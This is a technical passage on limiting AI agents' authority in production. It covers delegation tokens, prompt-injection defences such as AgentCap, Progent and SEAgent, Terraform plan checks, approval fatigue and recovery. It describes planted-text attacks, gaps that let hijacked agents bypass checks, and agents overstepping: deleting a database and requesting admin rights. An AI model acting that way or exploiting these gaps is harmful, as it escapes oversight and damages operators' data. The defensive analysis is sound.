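With token exchange, an agent has to contact the server each time it passes on less authority than it has. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service accepts a request only if it meets every caveat.

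The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the right code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. The release service picks a secret key K and computes:

*sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)*

*sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)*

To add a caveat to a macaroon, an agent uses the current signature as the key to compute a new one. It then replaces the old signature with the new one before passing the macaroon on.

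Suppose a third agent, the checking agent, confirms after the rollback that version 41 is running. The chain could look like this:

- sig₀ = HMAC(K, "task-7431")
- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "time < 14:30")
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "service = checkout")
- sig₃ = HMAC(sig₂, "new_version in {none, 41}")
- sig₄ = HMAC(sig₃, "operation = view")

The release service adds the time limit, the coordinating agent adds the next two caveats, and the deployment agent adds the last. ("None" covers requests that do not change the version.)

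| Holder | Signature it receives | What it can do until 14:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | sig₁ | View or roll back any production service |
| Deployment agent | sig₃ | View checkout or roll it back to version 41 |
| Checking agent | sig₄ | View checkout |

Now suppose an attacker takes over the checking agent and wants to roll back checkout. The release service refuses each attempt.

| What the checking agent sends | Why the release service refuses |
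|---|---|
| A rollback request with the macaroon unchanged | The caveat "operation = view" is false |
| The same request with that caveat deleted | The service computes sig₃ from K, which does not match the sig₄ in the macaroon |
| The same request with an extra caveat, "operation = roll back" | The signature is correct, but no request can satisfy both caveats |

To delete the last caveat successfully, the checking agent would need sig₃, which it cannot compute from sig₄. But the deployment agent has sig₃, and if both agents run under one account on the same machine, the checking agent might be able to read it from the deployment agent's files. A macaroon is a bearer token, so it needs the same protection as any other secret and should stay out of the models' context.

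The coordinating agent has more authority than it needs in this chain. A macaroon's permissions can only be narrowed, so an agent must hold every permission it passes on. The release service could reduce the danger by adding the service and version caveats itself, along with one that limits use of the macaroon to the deployment agent. The coordinating agent could then pass the macaroon on but not use it.

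A macaroon can also require proof from another service, a condition Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. For example, the release service could require proof that the incident is still open, which the deployment agent would get from the incident system and send with its request. If each proof lasts only a few seconds, every macaroon for the incident becomes useless within seconds of the incident being closed.

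The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires the key K, and anyone with K can also create new ones. Prakash concludes that any verifier could forge macaroons. This does little harm when the release service both issues and checks them, but it would be a serious problem if ten services shared the key.

Caveats can express limits on time and on a tool's parameters, although Prakash also describes them as too simple to do so. The examples that Birgisson and colleagues give include an expiry time, a range of permitted data and a list of permitted operations. The service that issues a macaroon determines what its caveats can express.

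### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first one with a private key, and any service that has the matching public key can check the token. Each signature covers the block's contents and a public key for the next block. This lets a holder add a block, but changing or removing an earlier one invalidates the token.

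In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token's first block grants permission to read and write one file, and other permissions on two more. The holder adds a block with a check that allows only reading the first file. The library accepts a request to read that file, but rejects requests to write to it or to read another.

A hijacked agent cannot gain the right to roll back payments by adding a correctly signed block that claims it, because the library evaluates the service's own rules in the context of the first block. Later blocks can only restrict the rights in that block.

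Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit for its longer chains and adds agent identities. Each delegation block records the delegating and receiving agents, the remaining permissions and the reason for the delegation. In one example, a coordinating agent may use every tool and spend $5. It lets a research agent use two tools and spend 50 cents, and the research agent lets a temporary agent use one tool and spend 10 cents.

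Prakash tested 100 attempts to widen a token by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry, and AIP rejected them all. AIP also rejected 600 attacks of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of those kinds, but let agents delegate more times than allowed and leave the reason blank. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so the comparison shows that AIP enforces its own extra rules. Repeating the same fixed check 100 times adds little evidence, because the outcome should be the same each time.

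AIP's budgets limit each token separately. Two agents with 50 cents each can spend a dollar between them, and the protocol leaves tracking the total to the surrounding system. AIP also does not prevent an attacker from using a copied token before it expires.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit and AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | The authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
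| Who can check it | Services that trust the server | Services that have the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Record of the agents involved | Nested actor claims, if the server adds them | None, unless a caveat names them | Named in each AIP delegation block |
| Ending authority early | Depends on the server | Deny-list or third-party proof | Separate revocation system |

Checking tokens offline makes them harder to revoke. Biscuit leaves revocation to other systems, and AIP mainly relies on tokens that last less than an hour. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) proposes signed revocation statements that a service can check offline, but a service that has not yet received the statement will still accept the token. A team that needs to stop a rollback within seconds is better off with an online check.

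Speed is a weak reason to choose between these formats for agents. In Prakash's test with two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds.

### AgentCap

A delegated token limits which requests an agent can make, but planted text can still lead the agent to make a harmful request within those limits. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines narrow tokens with checks on where a request's arguments came from. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for it. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

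The signed token has 13 fields. For the rollback, they might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | token-889 |
| Agent | Deployment agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Checkout rollback |
| Declared intent | Restore service |
| Session | incident-512 |
| Agent's trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 14:20:00 |
| Expiry | 14:20:30 |
| Number of calls allowed | 1 |
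| Permissions the agent must already hold | View checkout |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | Production changes |
| Reference to the audit record | record-3302 |

The policy engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

- The system has not confined the agent to a sandbox for earlier misbehaviour.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
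- The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds the prerequisite permissions in the same session.
- The new permission does not complete a forbidden combination.

Suresh and Gao do not treat the declared intent as evidence of good behaviour, because the model declares it itself. A misled deployment agent would declare "restore service" just as an honest one would. The intent field only stops an agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose under a different one.

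The trust score could delay recovery from an outage. It starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal or other anomaly, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. By default, the agent loses write permission after the second and is sandboxed after the third. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. In Suresh and Gao's sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of 0.8. If rollbacks had the same threshold, a single refusal would prevent the deployment agent from performing them until it had recorded 79 normal outcomes. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that provokes refusals.

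#### Delegated tokens

An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session if the policy permits that type of agent to delegate to the other. For a parent token with action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child token must satisfy:

*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d*

Suppose the coordinating agent has a token for three rollbacks of checkout within ten minutes, with a remaining depth of two. It can give the deployment agent a token for one rollback within five minutes, with a remaining depth of one. It cannot change the resource to payments, because *r′* would then differ from *r* and AgentCap would reject the request as malformed.

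The rule also prevents agents from narrowing tokens in some useful ways. The deployment agent cannot turn its rollback token into one that only lets the checking agent view checkout, although it could with a macaroon. The coordinating agent also cannot turn a token for all production services into one for checkout. The policy engine would have to issue a new token in each case.

The rule as written compares each child token only with its parent, so an agent allowed three calls could give three calls to each of two other agents unless the gateway also keeps a shared count.

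When an agent uses a delegated token, the gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original, including whether any has been revoked. Revoking the coordinating agent's token therefore also stops the deployment agent, which token exchange does not guarantee.

#### Checking where an argument came from

A policy can mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as protected. It also labels sources as trusted or untrusted. The user's instruction is normally trusted, while the free text in a document or tool reply is not. AgentCap records the values that appear in each source and rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted text. It still accepts a recipient who appears in both the user's instruction and an email.

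In the attack on checkout, the outsider recommends version 35 in a log entry. If Maria asked for version 41 and the shop's policy protects the version argument, AgentCap would refuse version 35 because it appears only in the log.

However, Maria may have written only "fix checkout". The agent would then need another trusted source for the version, such as the shop's deployment history. A history that lists every release also contains version 35, so the check might accept it. The shop would do better to label only one field as trusted, the version that ran immediately before the current one.

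Delegation can also let an untrusted value pass the origin check. This happens if the coordinating agent copies "35" from the log into its message and the deployment agent's policy treats that message as a trusted instruction. To prevent this, the system would have to keep the "untrusted" label on the value when it moves between agents. Suresh and Gao assume that attackers may control messages between agents, but their main experiments do not test this kind of relay.

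#### Results

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks of attacks through planted text. AgentDojo has 949 attack cases involving banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which the attacker tries to cause direct harm or steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap (%) | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap (%) |
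|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 69.92 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 69.92 |

The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change the model's written answer, used an argument the policy did not protect, or arrived through a field the policy had not labelled. The same gaps presumably existed with GPT-5.4, so the model's own resistance probably contributed to its zeros.

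AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks without an attack, agents completed three fewer with GPT-4o (3.1 percentage points) and seven fewer with GPT-5.4 (7.2 points). An agent can often try another way after a refusal, but a deployment agent may have only one correct way to restore a service.

The policies were well matched to the tests because Suresh and Gao wrote them from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks. They did not change the policies during the runs. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's list of which tool each user task legitimately needs. A company has no such list for future outages. The results therefore show that AgentCap can enforce a well-fitted policy, but they do not show how well a company could write one for cloud operations, which neither benchmark covers.

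With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap let through a similar share of attacks to Progent, another system that checks tool calls against a policy. Agents completed 74.88% of tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent. The same difference affects this comparison, since people prepared AgentCap's policies in advance, whereas the model wrote Progent's during the run.

Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not try attackers who adapt to the defence. The evidence on delegation is even more limited. In their own small scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

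The researchers also built a program that checks a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because the permission's prerequisites conflicted with a combination the policy forbade. A similar check could show, before an outage happens, that a policy makes an emergency rollback impossible.

### Lost purpose and harmful parameters

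A token preserves the limits written into it, but agents pass along the reason for the task as text, which can change at every step. Suppose Maria writes, "Payments are failing. If the payment provider is working, roll checkout back to version 41."

1. The coordinating agent tells the deployment agent, "Roll back checkout to version 41."
2. The deployment agent carries out the rollback and tells the checking agent, "Confirm that checkout is running version 41."
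3. The checking agent confirms it.

Every token is valid and every report is true, but the rollback was unnecessary because the payment provider was down, and customers still cannot pay. Maria's condition was dropped at the first step, and by the second, nobody was checking whether payments worked.

AIP requires a reason in every delegation block but checks only that the field isn't empty, so "routine maintenance" would pass. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open problem to describe a task's scope precisely enough for machines to enforce and clearly enough for people to understand.

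The shop could store Maria's exact words with the task and show them to every agent alongside that agent's own instructions. The deployment agent might then notice the missing condition, although nothing would force it to. If a program can test a condition, it is better to put that condition in the token. A third-party caveat could require proof from a monitoring service that the payment provider is working, and the release service would refuse the rollback without that proof.

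A permitted parameter can also be harmful, as version 41 would be if someone had moved its image tag. Free text is harder to restrict than a version number. If the checking agent may add one comment to Maria's incident ticket, a token can specify the ticket and allow a single call, but it can't list the acceptable comments in advance. A hijacked agent could post customers' addresses there, or leave an instruction for the next agent that reads the ticket. An origin check would not suit this parameter, since a useful comment often quotes the logs. Prasad and colleagues leave the safety of a request's contents outside their specification, and Prakash excludes harmful acts within an agent's permitted scope.

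### What the records must contain

If the rollback goes wrong, an investigator has to trace the change in the cluster back through two or three agents to Maria's request, and the log of the final request is not enough to do that.

| Question | What to record | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for what? | Maria's identity and exact words | Authorization server |
| Which agents passed the task on? | Sender, receiver, time, task identifier and parent token's identifier for each step | Authorization server or signed token blocks |
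| What could each agent do? | Permissions, call limit and expiry at each step | Authorization server or signed token blocks |
| What influenced the decision? | Each message, and the logs and tickets that the agent had read | The programs that run the agents |
| Which checks did the request pass? | Every approval and refusal, with the reason and the version of the policy | Policy engine and gateway |
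| What changed? | The complete request and the state of checkout before and after | Release service and cluster |

The task identifier should stay the same even when agents exchange one token for another. If the release service uses AWS, it can put the identifier in the session name so that it also appears in Amazon's log. Parent token identifiers are also necessary because a task can branch. If the deployment agent asks two other agents for help, a list of agents would not show which agent gave authority to which.

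The records should distinguish receiving a task from acting on it. In Prasad and colleagues' draft, an agent joins the chain only when it acts toward another service, so an agent that receives a request and does nothing does not appear in it. An optional signed acknowledgement can show that such an agent accepted the task.

An agent's own report of success is weak evidence. AIP lets an agent add a final block with its result and costs, but by default the agent that did the work also signs the report. The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true. Another agent or an outside service can confirm the result and sign it too, but AIP does not require this.

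Audit logs can also have gaps when a program makes a decision in one place and logs it in another. AgentCap creates the decision and its audit record together, and puts the record's identifier in the token before signing it. It also records refusals, which helps an investigator see what a hijacked agent tried before it succeeded.

The records should contain token identifiers rather than tokens, because anyone who finds a complete macaroon in a log can use it until it expires. Messages and tool replies may contain other secrets, so the shop has to restrict who can read them. It should also store the records where the agents cannot change them, so that a hijacked deployment agent cannot erase its part of the chain.

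## Checking and undoing changes to production

Good records let an investigator explain a harmful change after it happens. A company can also check a change before it takes effect and prepare to reverse it. The available checks depend on whether the agent changes production itself or only proposes changes.

### Direct changes and proposals

So far, the deployment agent has sent its own requests to the cluster. An agent can instead be limited to proposing changes, which it does by editing the files that describe the shop's systems. A separate pipeline then works out what the edit would do, shows the result to a reviewer and applies the edit with its own credentials.

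HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* describes a pipeline that saves Terraform's plan of the changes, waits for an engineer to review the plan, and then applies it. Read-only credentials are enough to make the plan, so the pipeline needs write access only to apply it.

*A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes a commercial version from Encore, a Stockholm company. The agent writes in the application's code that a service needs a database, and Encore's platform creates one in the customer's cloud account. Encore's founders told Smith that agents need no access to that account.

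If an agent can only propose changes, it has no production credential to misuse when it is mistaken or hijacked, and an engineer can see each change before it takes effect. These protections fail if the agent finds a credential elsewhere, as the agent at PocketOS did.

The main argument for direct changes is speed. Suppose a shop's checkout, which normally takes 100 orders a minute, is down. A rollback takes two minutes, and the pipeline and its reviewer add another twelve. The shop loses about 200 orders with a direct rollback and 1,400 with a reviewed one. Agents also often make repairs by trial and error, restarting one container, checking the result and then trying something else, and reviewing every step would add further delay. The pipeline may also depend on the system that has failed.

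The shop can combine the two approaches. The deployment agent could roll a service back to its previous version itself, which is a narrow change and usually easy to reverse, and only propose other changes.

An agent that proposes changes still has indirect authority, because the pipeline acts on its proposals. If the agent can approve its own proposals or edit the pipeline's steps, it can do anything the pipeline can. Even if it can do neither, an attacker can mislead it into proposing a harmful firewall rule with a plausible explanation. A reviewer who trusts the explanation will then let the pipeline apply the rule, which makes the pipeline the confused deputy.

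HashiCorp warns that if a pipeline passes secrets to Terraform when planning proposed changes, anyone who can propose a change can discover those secrets.

### A policy gate for the rollback

A policy gate is a check outside the model that applies fixed rules to each proposed action. Suppose the deployment agent proposes this call:

```text
roll_back(service="checkout", environment="production", to_version=41)
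```

The gate parses the call into fields and compares them with facts from the shop's own records.

| What the gate checks | Where it gets the facts | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The parsed request | Allow rollbacks, refuse deletions, ask about anything else |
| Target | The service's full name and the open incident | Ask if the incident concerns another service |
| Environment | The cluster that would receive the request | Refuse if it differs from the environment in the task |
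| Size of change | The whole request, the live state and the release history | Allow one service, its preceding version and the same number of copies |

The gate then allows the call, refuses it or asks an engineer.

| Proposed change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout from version 42 to 41 | Allow | It meets every rule |
| Checkout from version 42 to 35 | Refuse | Version 35 is not the preceding version |
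| Checkout to version 41 with zero copies | Refuse | It would take the service offline |
| Payments to its preceding version | Ask | The incident concerns checkout |
| All ten services to their preceding versions | Ask | It affects more than one service |
| A script that the gate cannot parse | Refuse | The gate cannot tell what it would do |

A gate that reads the whole request can catch the zero copies, which AWS's own policies would miss.

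Ji, Zhang and colleagues chose the three axes of UnderspecBench to match the parts of a request that a standard access control model uses: the action, the object and the environment. The agents they tested acted almost as often on production systems as on contained ones, so the gate should determine the environment without relying on the agent's judgement.

The gate also has to be placed where it can check what an action will do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, because the same click can do many things. Shell commands pose a similar problem. The command "python fix.py" reveals almost nothing about what the script will do. A gate in front of the cluster can check the request that the script eventually sends.

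### Why a plan needs checking for its effects

A change to Terraform files can look harmless and still destroy data. Suppose a coding agent tidies the shop's files and gives checkout's database a clearer name:

```diff
-resource "aws_db_instance" "db" {
+resource "aws_db_instance" "checkout_orders" {
```

Terraform identifies each resource by its address, which includes this name. According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, Terraform by default treats a changed address as an instruction to destroy the existing resource and create a new one. The shop's database would therefore be replaced with an empty one. In Smith's version of this scenario, the reviewer skims a large plan, sees what looks like a cosmetic change and approves it.

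A program can check the plan more reliably. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes a format for plans that other programs can read. For the rename, the relevant part would look like this, with most fields left out:

```json
"resource_changes": [
  {
    "address": "aws_db_instance.db",
    "change": { "actions": ["delete"] },
    "action_reason": "delete_because_no_resource_config"
  },
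  {
    "address": "aws_db_instance.checkout_orders",
    "change": { "actions": ["create"] }
  }
]
```

The shop's gate can refuse any plan in which a database's list of actions contains "delete". This rule also catches replacements, which Terraform writes as a deletion and a creation under one address. A rule that refused only replacements would miss the rename, because its deletion and creation are under separate addresses. The rule should use the actions rather than the reason codes, which HashiCorp describes as display hints that may change.

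The correct way to rename the database is to add a "moved" block, which identifies the old and new addresses as the same resource. Terraform then updates its records without changing the database. An agent could later cause the same damage by removing old "moved" blocks that look unnecessary. HashiCorp warns that Terraform would then plan to delete the resource for any configuration that still uses the old address.

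The gate has to compare values before and after a change as well as look for deletions, because Terraform lists many harmful changes as updates. Examples include opening a database to the internet and turning off its backups. Some of the new values remain unknown until Terraform applies the plan. When a value that matters is unknown, the safest rule is to ask an engineer.

According to Smith, the Encore platform does not delete a database when someone removes it from the code, and it asks a person to confirm before it removes anything that stores data.

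### Applying the plan that the engineer reviewed

Terraform's ordinary "apply" command makes a new plan each time it runs. If the pipeline uses it after the review, and someone has changed the infrastructure in the meantime, Terraform may make changes that nobody approved. The pipeline should instead apply the saved plan file. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform then performs the operations in that file without asking for confirmation.

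Terraform has some protection against outdated plans. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each recorded state has a serial number, which increases with every new snapshot, and a lineage, which identifies the state's history. Terraform refuses a saved plan unless both exactly match the latest snapshot. However, changing a resource by hand does not create a new snapshot, so both would still match.

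The approval also has to identify which plan it covers. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time, so that an approval for one plan cannot trigger a later one by mistake. The shop could also record a hash of the plan file with the approval and check it before applying the plan. Otherwise, an agent that can overwrite the file could get a harmless plan approved and then substitute another.

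These precautions can fail in two ways. Terraform cannot detect whether the credentials for planning and applying belong to the same cloud account, so the pipeline has to check. And HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, cannot apply a saved plan when engineers start runs from the command line and the service carries them out, which is a common arrangement. The engineer reviews a preview, but a later run makes a new plan. HashiCorp advises customers who work this way to approve runs promptly and prevent changes outside the pipeline.

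### Progent: rules for each task

The shop wrote its gate's rules for one operation. An agent with varied work needs different rules for each task, and writing them all by hand is impractical. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write these rules and a conventional program limit what the model can change.

A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. For the rollback, the rule might be:

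```text
allow roll_back when service == "checkout" and to_version == 41
```

Progent checks "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it sends the agent the reason for the block so that the agent can try something else.

The model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could influence. It may propose new rules as the agent learns more. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when

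*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Progent compares a new policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once. Suppose the current policy allows the checkout service to be rolled back to version 40 or 41. A new policy that allows only version 41 takes effect immediately. If planted text persuades the model to add version 35, the solver finds a call that the current policy blocks, and Progent requires approval.

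Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted-text attacks that Suresh and Gao also used for AgentCap.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9 |
| Initial rules only | 2.5 |
| Updated rules, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0 |
| Updated rules, with a careful person reviewing them | 0 |

On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many user tasks as before. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the success rate only slightly.

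The 1.0% result comes from a setup that simulated a careless user by approving every expansion, so it shows that the model wrote good rules, not that the solver stopped bad ones. The 0% result depends on an assumed reviewer who would never, for example, allow payments to arbitrary recipients. In Suresh and Gao's comparison, agents completed fewer tasks with Progent than with AgentCap.

Only 6% of the rule updates were expansions, so reviewers would see few requests. But an infrastructure agent may need an expansion for its most important step. If Maria writes "fix checkout", the initial rules might let the agent read logs but not roll anything back. Someone would then have to approve the rollback during the outage, unless the shop had approved that kind of expansion in advance.

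People also have to write Progent's permanent rules, such as a ban on deleting databases, which override the rules for individual tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version of Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete handwritten policies, and because planted text might loosen the rules during an update. The current version requires approval for such loosening, but this does not correct mistakes in the permanent rules.

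Companies can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy does not cover the agent's built-in tools. If one of those tools is a command line, the agent can use it to make changes in the cloud that bypass Progent's rules.

### SEAgent: rules about where information came from

SEAgent, by Ji, Wu and colleagues, is a framework for mandatory access control, in which a program has to follow centrally set rules regardless of instructions from its user or another program. SEAgent's rules concern how information moves through a system.

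Every tool gets five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases get fewer. SEAgent records each message, tool call and result as an arrow in a graph, and looks for forbidden paths before each new call. The shop could write this rule:

```text
Goal ask
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
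Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

The star stands for anything in between. If the coordinating agent reads a log containing customers' text and then requests a rollback from the deployment agent, the path matches, even though the deployment agent never saw the log. SEAgent would stop the attack on checkout and prompt an engineer, but it would also prompt an engineer before every legitimate rollback requested after an agent had read the logs.

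SEAgent's protection depends heavily on how tools are labeled. Ji and colleagues' rule against planted text applies only to tools labeled as reading external sources. The shop might label its log reader "local" because the logs are its own, and the rule would then not apply. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so the attack would succeed.

With four rules, SEAgent reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without it, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks had succeeded. The researchers wrote the rules with these kinds of attacks in mind. For example, InjecAgent's data thefts all send the data out by email, and one of the four rules covers that. The evidence on attacks that pass through several agents is a case study in which a malicious browsing agent asked another agent to unlock a front door.

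The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Ji and colleagues measured it on API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, in two ways.

| Tools needed | One combined request, without → with SEAgent (% correct) | Original conversations, without → with SEAgent (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33 → 74.73 | 75.82 → 77.78 |
| Two | 79.27 → 71.34 | 74.39 → 50.00 |
| Three or more | 63.43 → 67.91 | 66.67 → 77.78 |

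The researchers report no noticeable loss of usability overall, but the fall from 74.39% to 50.00% on two-tool tasks is large. The rules wrongly blocked only two tasks in the combined version. SEAgent's separate memory system was active only in the original conversations and may explain some of the loss in those conversations. The researchers also used a benchmark from AWS, but it covers travel and mortgages, and they turned off the security rules for it.

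| | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule describes | A tool and its arguments | A path between labelled tools, agents and databases |
| Call that matches no rule | Refused | Allowed |
| Who writes the rules | A model for each task, people for permanent rules | People |
| Other human work | Approving expansions | Labelling, or checking a model's labels |

Progent's default is safer for a production gate because someone will eventually forget to write a rule. SEAgent's paths address cases where information passes from a log to a coordinating agent and then to a deployment agent, which a check on the final call can miss. Neither paper tests its system on cloud operations.

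### Human approval

Both systems sometimes ask a person to decide, which helps only if that person reads the question. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic calls the loss of attention that frequent prompts cause "approval fatigue".

The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Suppose ten of every 1,000 prompts propose something dangerous. Users who accept 93% refuse 70, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none. A reviewer who refused exactly the ten dangerous prompts would accept 99%.

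A better test is to plant dangerous commands and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

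The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue, even if the exact rates would differ at a real company.

Anthropic tested the same commands on its auto mode, in which a second model checks each action in place of the user. This classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed, so adding an inattentive reviewer after the classifier would have stopped few more commands.

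The classifier did slightly worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its task. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

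By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People may reject a plan because they dislike its design, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests they pay more attention to one question about a whole piece of work than to dozens about single commands.

The shop should therefore reserve prompts for actions that are sometimes right but could do serious damage:

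- deleting anything that stores data
- changing several services at once
- granting permissions or opening a system to the internet
- acting on a target that the agent inferred and nobody named

Access grants are worth checking even when the task sounds minor. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, but a classifier blocked it.

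The agent can read the checkout service's status without asking a person for approval, and it can do the same for a rollback that meets all the gate's rules. The system should refuse actions that no task requires, such as turning off the audit log, rather than ask a person to approve them.

A useful prompt states the full name of the target, the environment, the effects and whether the shop can reverse them. The gate should supply these facts, because an agent's account can be persuasive but wrong. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. It also runs the classifier when one agent hands work to another, since the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as the user's.

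Somebody also has to be available to answer the agent's requests for approval. When Claude Code runs unattended, it stops after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. A deployment agent that stopped this way at 3 a.m. could leave checkout broken until an engineer woke up.

### Undoing a change

Some harmful changes will pass every check, so the shop also needs ways to reverse them. The shop can usually reverse a bad rollback easily by deploying version 42 again, but this restores only the program. Any faulty orders that version 41 wrote to the database in the meantime will remain there.

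**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, now including those made through its API, and customers can cancel a deletion immediately during that time. At PocketOS, rental businesses noticed the missing bookings the next morning, well within 48 hours. Because that deletion was not delayed, the founder could not announce the recovery until 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

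A 48-hour delay can be too short to protect data that people seldom use. If an agent deletes an archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data disappears at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The delay also fails if the agent's credential allows it to shorten the delay. And the delay applies only when an agent deletes the whole disk. If an agent logs in to the database and sets every order to zero, the change takes effect immediately.

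**Backups under separate control** cover those cases. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays deleting backups as well as volumes, and keeps extra copies at another site in case of disasters. The shop should keep its own copies in a different cloud account, where production systems can add backups but not change or delete them. The agent should not be able to reach any credential that opens that account.

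Restoring a backup loses any changes made since it was taken. If a shop backs up its data every hour and receives 100 orders a minute, it could lose up to 6,000 orders.

**Staged changes** prevent some damage. Railway's dashboard holds edits to a project in a list until the user reviews the differences and deploys them. Railway's own agent puts destructive operations in this list. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the list by calling the API directly, so a company also has to block any other route agents have to production.

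**Test restores** show whether the backups work. The shop could restore last night's copy to an isolated database each month, count the orders, run checkout against it and time the process. This would reveal a missing encryption key or a backup job that stopped months ago.

Some effects are permanent, however well the shop prepares. If an agent posts customers' addresses in a public repository, deleting the post does not remove the copies that others have made. The shop can revoke a leaked password, but an intruder still has whatever they read while it worked. It can refund a mistaken payment or apologise for a mistaken email, but only after the payment has gone through or the customer has received the email. The shop has to rely on checking these actions beforehand, because a delay or backup on the database cannot bring back data that has already left it.
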